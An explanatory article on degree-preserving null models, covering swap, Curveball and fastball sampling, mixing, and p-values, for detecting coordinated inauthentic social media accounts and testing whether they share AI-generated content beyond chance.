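# Degree-preserving null models for detecting coordinated inauthentic accounts and their sharing of AI-generated content

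## What are coordinated inauthentic accounts, and why compare their sharing with chance?

Coordinated inauthentic accounts are social media accounts that act together while hiding who runs them, or hiding that one operator runs them all. Because they pose as strangers to one another, a single profile rarely reveals the operator, so researchers look for reposts, links, hashtags or pictures that the accounts have in common. But busy accounts that repost popular material also have a lot in common, even when no operator controls them. A degree-preserving null model helps separate these cases statistically. It randomly reshuffles who shared what, while preserving how much each account shared and how many accounts shared each post. This shows how much overlap those two factors produce alone. The same method can show whether suspected accounts share more AI-generated content than expected by chance.

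### Coordinated, inauthentic, or both

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had exploited the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, traces how the definition changed. At first Facebook meant any group of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. By October 2019 fake accounts had to be central to the operation. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy also requires the operators to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, and drops an earlier condition that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

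That last change fits what researchers find. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that surfaced among Japanese posts and mostly repeated wordings that other accounts were also repeating. Their posts were overwhelmingly non-political. X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

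A campaign that a state or another organised actor runs through such accounts is usually called an information operation. Platforms have published lists of accounts they attribute to some of these operations, and researchers use the lists to check their methods. Not all the listed accounts are fake. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) commits the company to also removing authentic accounts that take a direct part in a domestic campaign built on fake ones.

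Coordination and inauthenticity often occur together, but either can occur alone. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues) gives the examples of activists who coordinate openly under their own names and a person who runs one fake account without coordinating with anyone. Mannocci and colleagues describe how, in June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away, leaving rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its policy, since they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

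The distinction matters because detection methods pick up both kinds. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million tweets from late 2023 and found 541 accounts in 11 coordinated groups. Accounts in one group had pasted the same call for restraint, with a link to a ceasefire petition promoted on the website of the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of automated retweeting accounts joined in, but they could not confirm it. Most of the other groups did advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian mobilisation, and the widely amplified misleading claims appeared in only three of the 11 groups.

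In the British election data, too, small activist groups were among the most tightly coordinated, including campaigners over women's state pension age and opponents of a tax known as the loan charge. Nizzoli and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, which tested earlier network measures under realistic conditions and found that they could not separate activists and fan communities from inauthentic groups. Records of who shared what provide evidence about coordination, but showing that accounts are inauthentic requires other evidence.

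### Who shared what

An item is anything two accounts can both share, such as a post, link, hashtag, image, video, or cluster of near-identical texts. Every method here starts from a table with a row for each account and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the account shared the item and 0 if it did not. The invented example below has four accounts and five posts.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | Activity |
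|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Account C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Account D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Popularity | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

An account's activity is the number of items it shared (its row total). An item's popularity is the number of accounts that shared it (its column total). The overlap of two accounts is the number of items that both shared. A and B have an overlap of 2 (posts 1 and 2), C and D have an overlap of 2 (posts 1 and 5), and every other pair has an overlap of 1 (post 1).

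The table can also be drawn as a network, the account-item network, with a line from each account to each item it shared. Network scientists call it bipartite because it has two kinds of node and lines run only between the two kinds. An account's activity and an item's popularity are the degrees of their nodes, meaning the number of lines at each, hence the term "degree-preserving". Neal, Cadieux and colleagues (2023), in *Pattern detection in bipartite networks*, describe the same structure in ecology, linking species to the places they live, and in political science, linking legislators to the bills they sponsor.

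Projection turns this into a network of accounts by dropping the items and joining any two accounts that have at least one item in common. In the example, it joins all six pairs because everyone shared post 1, so the network shows no separate groups. On a real platform, a single viral post links thousands of accounts in the same way, so the raw projection is nearly useless until someone decides which links are meaningful.

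### Similarity and a cut-off

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for deciding whether accounts are coordinated, which Elmas and colleagues still use. The method starts with a conjecture about what suspicious behaviour would look like, which determines the indicator, the type of item to compare. An investigator might choose co-retweets (retweets of the same tweet by two accounts) if they suspect hidden amplification, or images if they suspect a shared stock of propaganda. This stage also excludes accounts with very little activity, since they have too few shares to compare.

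Rare items then get more weight than common ones. The usual scheme is called TF-IDF. In one version, an item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. In the example, post 1 has a weight of 0.69, posts 2 and 5 have 1.10, and posts 3 and 4 have 1.61.

Each account is now a list of weights, with a zero for every item it did not share. Cosine similarity compares two accounts by multiplying their lists item by item, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Accounts with nothing in common score 0, and accounts with identical lists score 1. For A and B, the shared items give 0.69² + 1.10², or about 1.69, and the two lengths multiply to 4.28, so the similarity is 0.39. C and D score 1.00. The remaining pairs, which have only the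 viral post in common, score 0.18.

The analyst then keeps only the highest similarities and identifies the clusters that remain. In the simplest version, these clusters are connected components, sets of accounts linked to one another directly or through other members.

Pacheco and colleagues applied this method to 11,669 accounts that had tweeted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria targeted by disinformation campaigns. They compared accounts by the tweets they retweeted, required at least ten retweets from each, and kept the top 0.5% of links. One of the resulting clusters retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets, and another retweeted messages opposing them. For images, they studied the Hong Kong protests. They matched pictures by colour, so that a slightly cropped or brightened copy still counted as the same item, and scored each pair of accounts by dividing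 the number of pictures both had posted by the number either had posted. Keeping the top 1% of links left three suspicious clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them, which together contained 315 of the 2,945 accounts. Pacheco and colleagues state explicitly that these results do not reveal a group's intent or authenticity.

The weak point is the cut-off, because the data don't determine where to set it. In the four-account example, keeping one link yields a single suspicious pair, C and D. Keeping two links adds A and B, and keeping all six puts everyone in one group. A percentage cut-off also keeps some links whether or not any accounts are coordinated. If every one of those 11,669 accounts had acted alone, the rule would still have kept the top 0.5% of links, and if a single operator had run half of them, it would have discarded most of that operator's links.

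Pacheco and colleagues checked some clusters by hand. Precision, the fraction of flagged accounts that really were coordinated, was high for co-retweets, but that result comes from one dataset and one set of human judgements, so it can't be assumed to hold when someone applies the 0.5% threshold to other data. Elmas and colleagues instead kept one link in every hundred thousand, which removed every link based on hashtags, web addresses or images. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues conclude that researchers typically choose such thresholds arbitrarily.

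Nizzoli and colleagues object that no single threshold could be right. When they raised theirs step by step, the loan-charge group stayed nearly whole until only about the strongest tenth of links remained, while a group attacking the Labour party began to lose members at around the midpoint. A single fixed threshold would therefore misdescribe at least one of the two groups.

### Chance as the yardstick

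An analyst wants to know how often two unconnected accounts would overlap as much as a given pair does. Pacheco and colleagues proposed estimating this by shuffling the account-item network, but left it to future work. This requires a null model, a rule for generating networks that keep chosen features of the real one and are otherwise random. The analyst generates many such networks, measures the pair's overlap in each, and compares the observed overlap with those values. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of an overlap at least as large as the one observed. Neal and colleagues give the example of a p-value of 0.02, where only 2% of the random networks match or exceed the real one. By the common convention that p-values under 0.05 are significant, that pattern would be considered non-random.

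The null model must include both account activity and item popularity, because busy accounts overlap more than quiet ones and many accounts share the same viral post. The strictest version, the fixed-degree model, exactly preserves how many items each account shared and how many accounts shared each item. Software can sample from it by repeatedly swapping items between accounts. The soft-degree model preserves these totals only on average across the random networks. An account-only model preserves account activity but lets item popularity vary freely.

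Under the fixed-degree model, post 1 must stay with all four accounts because all four shared it. The other six shares can be arranged in exactly 34 ways that leave all the totals unchanged. A and B overlap on two or more posts in 22 of these arrangements, which gives a p-value of 0.65. C and D do so in only 4, which gives 0.12. Although both pairs share two posts, chance explains A and B's overlap much more easily. Neither p-value is convincing evidence against chance, and a table this small could hardly produce one that is.

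In that example, cosine similarity happened to rank the pairs in the same order as the p-values, but it does not always do so. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the hashtag use of two pairs of accounts in a dataset built around an information operation from Cuba. The pairs had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74, so any fixed cut-off near 0.7 would treat them alike. Yet the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning its similarity was lower than chance alone would usually produce. The p-values differ because the similarity expected by chance rises with activity. For two equally active accounts, the typical similarity under the paper's null model rises from about 0.2 when each has used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 at 500 uses, and TF-IDF weighting does not remove the effect.

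A high p-value means only that the hashtags give no evidence against the busy pair, which may still be coordinated. A low p-value is calculated on the assumption that only chance is at work, so it is not the probability that two accounts are innocent. P-values do provide an error rate, which a similarity cut-off lacks. If the null model describes unconnected accounts well, a cut-off of 0.01 flags at most about one in a hundred unconnected pairs. Among a million such pairs, that is still up to ten thousand false alarms, so large datasets need a much stricter cut-off. But the null model may describe unconnected accounts poorly. Silva and colleagues note that their model ignores topics and communities, so an overlap above chance may reflect shared interests.

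### Sharing the same things, and sharing AI-generated things

Two claims about a set of suspected accounts are easy to confuse. The first is that pairs of them share the same items more than chance would produce, which is evidence of coordination. The second is that the group as a whole shares AI-generated items more than chance would produce, which describes what the group spreads. Testing the second claim also requires a list of suspects and a label on every item for whether it was machine-generated. The labels often come from an AI detector, a classifier that estimates whether a text, image or recording was machine-generated and that makes mistakes.

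The same null model can test whether accounts coordinate and whether they share unusually many AI-generated posts, and the answers can differ. Suppose that posts 2 and 5 in the table carry AI-generated images and that C and D are the suspects. Between them they shared an AI-generated post twice. They do the same in 16 of the 34 possible tables, a p-value of 0.47, so their sharing of AI images is not unusual, even though their overlap with each other was the more surprising of the two overlaps in the example. An operator may also push a hundred accounts to repost the same human-written newspaper article. Conversely, fans of a genre of AI art may share far more of it than chance predicts without any two of them acting together.

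## How does a swap-based null model keep every degree fixed?

The invented table of four accounts and five posts has only 34 arrangements with the same totals, so anyone can find its p-values by listing them all. This is impossible even for some small real tables. Charles Darwin recorded which of 13 finch species lived on which of 17 Galápagos islands, and 67,149,106,137,567,626 different tables have the same row and column totals as his, a count that Neal (2023) cites in *A stopping rule for randomly sampling bipartite networks with fixed degree sequences*. An analyst therefore has to work with a random sample of tables. The sample represents chance fairly only if every possible table is equally likely to be drawn, which statisticians call uniform sampling.

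The finch example reflects the method's origin in ecologists' tables of species and islands. Some species colonise islands better than others, and some islands support more species, so two species can share many islands without affecting each other. *Network motifs and their origins* traces the first rigorous tests of such tables to Connor and Simberloff in 1979, followed by Stone in 1988 and Stone and Roberts in 1992. All of them randomised the table while holding the row and column totals constant. Their work was part of a long dispute over whether competition keeps species apart, in which a pair sharing surprisingly few islands counted as evidence that it does. The same procedure, applied to accounts and posts, can pick out pairs of accounts that share surprisingly many posts.

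### The checkerboard swap

A swap starts with two shares picked at random, say account A's share of item 1 and account B's share of item 2. The program exchanges the items, so that A has now shared item 2 and B has shared item 1. It refuses the exchange if either account had already shared the item it would receive, since a cell of the table can't hold a 1 twice. In the block of four cells where the two accounts meet the two items, a permitted swap looks like this:

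| | Item 1, before | Item 2, before | Item 1, after | Item 2, after | Row total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Account B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The block looks like a piece of a checkerboard, hence the name. In a swap, each of its rows and columns loses one 1 and gains another. The rest of the table stays the same, so no number of swaps can change an account's activity or an item's popularity.

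In the table of four accounts, A shared post 3 and C shared post 5. After the swap, A has post 5 and C has post 3. The overlap of C and D falls from 2 to 1, and the overlap of A and D rises from 1 to 2. The sum of all the overlaps stays at 8 because a post shared by n accounts adds n(n − 1)/2 to the sum, whichever accounts they are, so swaps only move overlap from one pair to another.

The program often has to reject a swap. For example, it can't swap A's share of post 2 with B's share of post 4, because B has already shared post 2. Every share of post 1 is also fixed in place, so only 9 of the 45 ways to pick two shares from this table allow a swap.

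### The whole procedure

Domagalski, Neal and Sagan (2019) set out the fixed-degree test as a sampling loop in *backbone*, the paper on their software package of that name. With swaps as the way to draw each random table, the procedure is:

1. Record the overlap of every pair of accounts in the real table.
2. Pick two shares at random and swap them if the swap is permitted. Count one step either way.
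3. Repeat step 2 many times. The result is one random table.
4. Record the overlap of every pair in the random table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N random tables.
6. For each pair, count the random tables in which its overlap is at least as large as in the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + N).

The smallest case that shows all of this has three accounts and three items. Accounts P and Q each shared one item, and account R shared two. Items X and Y were each shared by one account, and item Z was shared by two. Exactly five tables fit these totals.

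| | P shared | Q shared | R shared | Overlap of P and R | Tables one swap away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | Z | Z | X, Y | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Table 2 | Y | Z | X, Z | 0 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Table 3 | Z | Y | X, Z | 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Table 4 | X | Z | Y, Z | 0 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Table 5 | Z | X | Y, Z | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |

P and R overlap in two of the five tables (3 and 5). If a real dataset looked like Table 3, the probability of an overlap at least that large would be 2/5, or 0.4, so the overlap would be unremarkable.

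### Reaching every table

Sampling by swaps is useful only if swaps can reach every table with the required row and column totals. H. J. Ryser proved in 1957 that they can. *Traces of matrices of zeros and ones* (Ryser, 1960) restates this result, the interchange theorem, which says that a series of swaps can turn any table of zeros and ones into any other with the same row and column totals.

Swaps can turn any table into any other with the same row and column totals. Because the totals agree, each row and each column has as many cells where only the first table has a 1 as cells where only the second does. The differing cells can therefore be traced in closed loops that alternate between the two kinds, moving along a row and then along a column. A loop of four cells is a checkerboard, which one swap removes. A longer loop always allows a swap that shortens it or splits it into smaller loops,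 so repeated swaps eventually remove every difference. Tables 2 and 5 above differ in six cells, and it takes two swaps to turn one into the other, for instance by way of Table 1.

### Why a refused swap counts as a step

Skipping swap attempts that change nothing gives the wrong answer, because some tables have more neighbours than others. In the last column above, Table 1 is one swap away from four tables and each of the others is one swap away from three.

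If the program counts only successful swaps, every step moves to a neighbour, and in the long run the program visits each table in proportion to its number of neighbours. Table 1 then makes up 4/16 of the sample and each of the others 3/16, when every table should make up 1/5. As a result, the sample understates the probability that P and R overlap (0.375 instead of 0.4) and overstates it for P and Q (0.25 instead of 0.2).

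Counting rejected swaps as steps fixes this. The example has four shares, so there are six ways to pick two of them. From Table 1, four of the six picks lead to another table and two leave it unchanged. From each of the other tables, three picks lead to another table and three change nothing. Each move between two tables, such as Table 1 to Table 2, has a probability of 1/6, and so does its reverse. If the five tables are equally likely at one step, each gains as much probability as it loses, so they are still equally likely at the next. The same argument holds for a table of any size, since a swap and its reverse always have the same probability.

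Ecologists ran into this problem in practice. *A fast and unbiased procedure to randomize ecological binary matrices* (Strona, Nappo and colleagues, 2014) describes the common swap methods as biased towards tables with many checkerboards, and therefore many neighbouring tables one swap away. An earlier remedy, Miklós and Podani's "trial swap", fixes the number of attempted swaps in advance and counts failed attempts towards it.

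### Curveball: trading whole lists

Swaps are slow because each one changes little and many attempts fail. In the finch table there are 10,608 ways to choose two species and two islands, and only about 3% of these blocks are checkerboards, according to the count in *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019).

Strona and colleagues proposed a faster method, the Curveball algorithm, which they explained with children trading baseball cards. Each child holds a set of different cards, trades one card for one card, and never accepts a card they already have. Each child therefore always has the same number of cards, and each card always has the same number of owners. For accounts, the program picks two at random and compares the items they shared. Items that both accounts shared stay where they are. The program pools the items that only one of them shared, shuffles the pool,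 and deals back to each account as many as came from it.

If account A has posts 1, 2 and 3 and account C has posts 1 and 5, post 1 stays on both lists and posts 2, 3 and 5 go into the pool. A gets two posts from the pool and C gets one. Two accounts that each have a hundred posts that the other lacks would exchange about fifty on average in a single trade, which would otherwise take about fifty successful swaps.

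Strona and colleagues compared swaps with Curveball trades on a random table of 100 rows and 100 columns, half of it filled. They tracked the percentage of cells that differed from the original until it levelled off at around 50%. This took about 50,000 attempted swaps but fewer than 200 Curveball trades. Each trade involves more work than a swap, so the saving in time was smaller, about twentyfold.

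They supported the claim that Curveball samples uniformly with worked cases, including the five-table example, and simulation. Carstens published the general proof in 2015. Neal and colleagues explain in their review that the proof also settled which steps a program may skip when the lists don't change. It may skip a step if the two accounts could trade but the random deal returns the same lists. If the accounts have nothing to trade because one list contains everything on the other, the program must count the step, or uniform sampling is no longer guaranteed.

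Strona and colleagues had thought both kinds could be skipped. The mistake does not show in their example, because each of the five tables contains exactly one pair of accounts with nothing to trade, so skipping those pairs affects every table equally. It does show in the four-account table. The observed table has one such pair, C and D, whose lists are identical. But the same totals also permit a table in which A shared posts 1, 2 and 3, B shared 1, 4 and 5, C shared 1 and 2, and D shared 1 and 5. That table has two such pairs, since A's list contains all of C's and B's contains all of D's. A program that skipped these pairs would visit the observed table five times for every four visits to the other one.

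Godard and Neal's *fastball* (2021) carries out the same trade faster. Curveball needs each list in sorted order so that it can compare two of them in one pass, and it has to sort them again after every shuffle. Fastball shuffles a list of account names instead. For A and C, the names are A, A and C, because A has two unshared posts and C has one. If the shuffled order is C, A, A, the program goes through both lists of posts in ascending order and gives each unshared post to the next name. Post 2 goes to C, and posts 3 and 5 go to A. Post 1 is on both lists and stays on both. The new lists are already in order, so the program doesn't need to sort them.

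Fastball has the same possible outcomes as Curveball, with the same probabilities, so Carstens's proof covers it too. In Godard and Neal's timings, fastball was 2.2 times faster with a thousand items and about four times faster with a million. On a table of 102 US senators and 5,086 bills, it cut the sampling time from about 27 minutes to about 11.

### How many steps are enough?

The proofs guarantee uniform sampling only if the program takes enough steps, and nobody knows in general how many it needs (the mixing time). Brugger, Chinazzo and colleagues, in *Exploiting Phase Transitions for the Efficient Sampling*, dismiss the known upper limits for swaps as useless in practice. One of them grows with the fourteenth power of the number of nodes, so for a hundred nodes it is at least 10²⁸ steps. A method mixes rapidly if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some power of the table's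 size. Carstens and Kleer (2017), in *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices*, proved that Curveball mixes rapidly whenever a swap method does, but this doesn't tell an analyst how many steps to run.

With no steps, every "random" table is a copy of the real one and every p-value is 1. Too few steps leave the tables too similar to the original, which tends to raise p-values and hide coordination. For example, suppose the real data is Table 3, where P and R overlap and the correct probability of that overlap is 0.4. If the program deals items back as in fastball and starts each sample from Table 3, the probability is 0.72 after one trade, 0.43 after five and 0.40 after ten.

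Neal ran an experiment on the same case, drawing 1,000 tables from a fixed starting point. A standard statistical test still detected unequal frequencies among the five possible tables after one, two and five trades, but not after ten. Strona and colleagues had calculated that five trades were enough to bring every table's probability within about one percentage point of 20%. The two findings are compatible because Strona and colleagues assumed that accounts which can trade always exchange at least one item, while fastball sometimes gives accounts back the same lists.

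For larger tables, people use rules of thumb that disagree. Neal and colleagues quote one from network science, more than four swaps for every share in the table. Ecologists have commonly used 30,000 to 50,000 swaps for tables smaller than 100 by 100. Brugger and colleagues give m log m attempts as a safe number, where m is the number of shares, since by then each share should have come up at least once. For the finch table, which has 122 shares, the first rule gives 488 swaps, the second at least 30,000, and the third about 590 attempts, using natural logarithms. The rules also count different things. If the 488 are successful swaps, they would take roughly 10,000 attempts, because the finch table has few checkerboards.

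The code that Strona and colleagues published performs five trades per row, and Neal points out that they gave no reason for this number. He proposes a stopping rule instead. The program produces 1,000 tables in parallel and regularly measures the fraction of cells in each that differ from the real table. It stops when the spread of these fractions no longer differs significantly from the spread at the previous check.

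Neal tried the rule on 665 sets of totals small enough that every possible table could be listed. On average, 87.5% of the samples passed a test for uniformity. Since that test wrongly fails 5% of perfectly uniform samples, he puts the true rate nearer 92%. The rule stopped after about four trades per row in these small cases, but after nine for the finch table and eleven for a table of 100 senators and 5,357 bills. Five trades per row may therefore be too few for tables of even moderate size. The approach's weakness is that distances can level off before the tables are fully mixed, and a large table has too many possibilities to list as a check.

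Brugger and colleagues use a different signal to decide when to stop swapping, and it applies directly to accounts. In the fixed-degree model, a pair's expected overlap depends only on its two activities and on totals that are the same for every pair. Two pairs with matching activities must therefore have the same expected overlap, even if their real overlaps differ widely. The program can follow several such pairs and keep swapping until their average overlaps agree to within about 1%. On Netflix film ratings, the overlaps of four pairs of films started far apart and converged. The check takes little computation and can expose a run that is too short, but agreement among the followed pairs does not guarantee that the others have converged.

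### Samples that resemble each other

The analyst also has to decide where each new random table starts. Strona and colleagues describe two methods used by ecologists. In the "independent swap", the program returns to the real table each time and performs a full run of swaps, ideally more than 30,000. In the "sequential swap", it does one long run first and then records a new table after every further swap. The sequential swap takes much less computation and was still the more common method in 2014.

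If each sampled table is one swap away from the last, the two differ in only four cells. One swap changes two accounts' lists, so in a table with thousands of accounts, nearly every pair has the same overlap in one sample as in the next. A thousand such samples may contain little more information about a given pair than a handful of independent ones, and the pair's p-value can be too high or too low by chance.

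A compromise is to continue from the last table but take many steps between recordings, though how many is again a matter of judgement. Miklós and Podani advised enough attempts to produce, on average, two successful swaps for every 1 in the table. *Diatom Cooccurrence Shows Less Segregation than Predicted from Niche Modeling*, a study of single-celled algae, tried this but raised the number to ten because some tables still resembled the ones before them.

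*Exact sampling and counting for fixed-margin matrices* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) showed that exact uniform sampling is possible for many real datasets, with no chain of swaps and so no mixing time. Strona and colleagues describe one such method as limited to tables with fewer than 100 rows and columns in total, or to larger ones that are mostly empty. Account-item networks are mostly empty, but they can have millions of rows.

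### From samples to a p-value

The formula in step 6 adds 1 to the top and bottom of the plain proportion that Neal and colleagues and Brugger and colleagues use. That proportion can be exactly zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced the observed overlap. But the real table is one of the tables the null model can produce. If only chance was at work, it is one more draw alongside the N random ones, and it always matches its own overlap, so it belongs in both counts. When none of 1,000 random tables reaches the observed overlap, the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. When 400 of them do, it is 401/1,001, which is almost the same as the uncorrected 0.4.

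The number of samples also limits precision. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing alternatives to the fixed degree sequence model*, used 1,000 Curveball samples per test. If a pair's true p-value is 0.05, estimates from 1,000 independent samples will mostly fall between 0.036 and 0.064, so a pair near the cut-off can be significant in one run but not in the next. Godard and Neal calculated that testing reliably for both unusually large and unusually small overlaps at the 0.05 level takes 164,710 samples.

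Ranking pairs by how surprising they are takes fewer samples. Brugger and colleagues ranked pairs of Netflix films by how surprising their shared audience was and checked how many top-ranked pairs were sequels from the same series. The success rate was 0.1% with 48 samples, 20% with 64, and 42% with 384, and using 16,384 added almost nothing. An investigator who only wants a list of the most suspicious pairs for manual review may therefore need only a few hundred samples, though the number at which the ranking jumped from useless to nearly as good as possible differed between datasets.

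A strict cut-off requires more random tables, because with N tables the add-one formula can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1). An analyst who tests a million pairs and accepts only p-values of one in a million or less needs at least 999,999 random tables before any pair can qualify. On large datasets, this amount of computation is the main reason to consider the soft-degree model, which lets the analyst calculate p-values without drawing any tables.

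## Which degrees should be preserved?

The account-only model doesn't require generating random tables either. Because it lets post popularity vary, a standard formula gives the chance overlap of two accounts almost instantly. But the model also assumes that an account is as likely to share an obscure post as a viral one, which on social media can cause thousands of ordinary accounts to be flagged as suspicious.

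### Expected overlap with and without popularity

Take two accounts, U and V, with activities r and s, in data that contains K items. Under the account-only model each account picks its items at random, and no item is likelier than another. U shares a given item with probability r/K, and V shares it with probability s/K. The choices are independent, so the probability that both share it is rs/K². Adding this up over all K items gives

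expected overlap = rs / K

*Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) also derives the full distribution of the overlap, which is hypergeometric. V's items are like s marked cards in a deck of K, and the overlap is the number of marked cards in a hand of r. The probability of an overlap of exactly k is C(s, k) × C(K − s, r − k) / C(K, r), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

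Keeping popularity as well changes the odds for each item. Suppose c accounts shared an item, and let T be the number of shares in the whole table. A reshuffle hands out all T shares again, and r of the T places belong to U. Each of the item's c shares lands on U with a probability of about r/T, so U ends up with the item with a probability of about rc/T. That leaves c − 1 shares for everyone else, and V gets one of them with a probability of about s(c − 1)/T. Multiplying the two and adding up over all items gives

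expected overlap ≈ rs × (sum of c(c − 1) over all items) / T²

Both formulas include activity as the product rs. Only the fixed-degree formula also depends on how popular the posts are, and each post's contribution to its sum grows roughly with the square of its number of sharers. A post with 1,000 sharers therefore adds as much as 11,100 posts with 10 sharers each.

Suppose 9,950 accounts each share 20 of 10,000 items, for a total of 199,000 shares. Of these items, 9,900 have 10 sharers each and the other 100 are viral, with 1,000 sharers each. The account-only model gives an expected overlap between two accounts of 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04. In the fixed-degree model, the ordinary items contribute 9,900 × 10 × 9 = 891,000 to the sum and the viral ones contribute 100 × 1,000 × 999 = 99,900,000. Multiplying the total by 20 × 20 and dividing by 199,000² gives 1.02, about 25 times as much.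 The viral items, 1% of all items, account for 99% of this expected overlap.

An exact count confirms the approximation. Swaps never change the total overlap, which here is 100,791,000 / 2. There are 49,496,275 pairs of accounts, so the average overlap is 1.018 items per pair. Since all the accounts have the same activity, every pair has this same expected overlap under the fixed-degree model.

| | Account-only model | Fixed-degree model |
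|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Probability of an overlap of 2 or more | 0.0007 | 0.27 |
| Probability of an overlap of 5 or more | 3 in 10 billion | 0.002 |

A Poisson estimate with a mean of 1.02 gives 0.004 for the last cell. The true value is about half that, because fixing the account's total at 20 shares makes an unusually high number of viral posts less likely than it is under the Poisson distribution.

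Of almost 50 million pairs of accounts, about 100,000 will overlap on five or more items even if every account acts alone. Under the account-only model, the chance of seeing even one such pair would be about one in seventy. At a cut-off of 0.01, that model would flag every pair with two items in common, some 13 million pairs. Skewed item popularity causes the whole discrepancy. If the same 199,000 shares fell evenly on all 10,000 items, the fixed-degree model would give an expected overlap of 0.038 and the choice of model would hardly matter.

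Neal and colleagues warn in their review that the rc/T estimate holds only for sparse tables without hubs, meaning nodes with extremely many links. In the earlier table of four accounts and five posts, account A has an activity of 3, post 1 has a popularity of 4 and there are 10 shares, so rc/T is 1.2, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. For accounts C and D, the formula gives an expected overlap of 0.64, but the expected overlap across the 34 possible tables is 1.12, because both accounts share post 1 in every table. Brugger and colleagues credit their co-author Katharina Zweig with proving that simple independence estimates are wrong when degrees are skewed. The formula is useful for a rough estimate of overlap, but p-values for very busy accounts should come from sampling or from properly fitted probabilities.

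### Why busy accounts resemble each other

The product rs also explains why the quiet pair and the busy pair in the Cuban hashtag data had nearly equal similarity but opposite p-values.

Silva and colleagues start from a list with one row for each use of a hashtag, recording the account and the hashtag. Their null model shuffles the hashtag column and keeps the account column fixed. They approximate the shuffle by drawing hashtags at random from the list, 100,000 times for each combination of activities, so each hashtag's popularity stays constant only on average. Two accounts with ten uses each get mostly different hashtags, but two accounts with 500 uses each get so many that both approach the overall mix in the data, and so end up with nearly the same mix without any contact.

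In a sample of roughly 800,000 account pairs that shared at least one hashtag, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, although many had high similarity. A null model that ignored activity would have flagged many of those pairs, so the case for preserving activity is as strong as the case for preserving popularity.

### How far the partly constrained models go wrong

Neal and colleagues (2021) measured how much this choice changes the result. They generated random 100-by-100 tables, whose rows and columns can stand for accounts and items, with about a tenth of the cells filled. They combined five shapes for the row totals with five for the column totals and produced 100 tables for each of the 25 combinations. In every table they linked the pairs with significant overlap, once under the fixed-degree model and once under each alternative. They then compared the networks by Jaccard similarity,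 the number of links two networks share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Null model | What it keeps | Totals that made it fail | Similarity then | Similarity for more favourable totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-only | Activity | Right-tailed popularity | 0.186 | 0.863 |
| Item-only | Popularity | Right-tailed or uniform activity | 0.084 | 0.617 |
| Total-only | Number of shares | Right-tailed popularity, or right-tailed or uniform activity | 0.1 | 0.724 |

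Totals are right-tailed when most accounts share little and a few share a great deal, or when most items have few sharers and a few have very many. Such totals are common in real networks, and social media data usually has them on both sides, which is the worst case for all three models. The shape of activity made little difference to the account-only model, since it keeps activity exactly. The item-only model's networks also differed from the fixed-degree ones whenever popularity was uniform (0.151). The soft-degree model's similarity to the fixed-degree model was only 0.314 at the same significance level but 0.865 at a more lenient one, so it differed mainly in being stricter.

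These tables contained no groups, so the links in them were chance results. Similarity measures whether two models flag the same pairs, not whether either is right to flag them. To test whether the models were right, Neal and colleagues planted groups in a second experiment. They generated tables of 200 rows and 1,000 columns with right-tailed row and column totals, and randomly assigned every row and column to one of two groups. Then they made checkerboard swaps until a chosen fraction of the 1s lay within a group, from 50% (no pattern) to 80% (a strong one). At 80%, accounts (the rows) share four items (the columns) from their own group for every one from the other group.

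They scored each resulting network of accounts by its modularity, the fraction of links inside groups minus the fraction expected from random linking. For two equal groups, the maximum is 0.5. With the strongest pattern, the fixed-degree and soft-degree networks reached 0.49, so nearly all their links joined accounts from the same group. The account-only network reached 0.39, or roughly nine in ten links inside groups. The item-only and total-only networks reached 0.18 and 0.15. When 65% of the shares lay within groups, the fixed-degree and soft-degree networks still reached 0.37.

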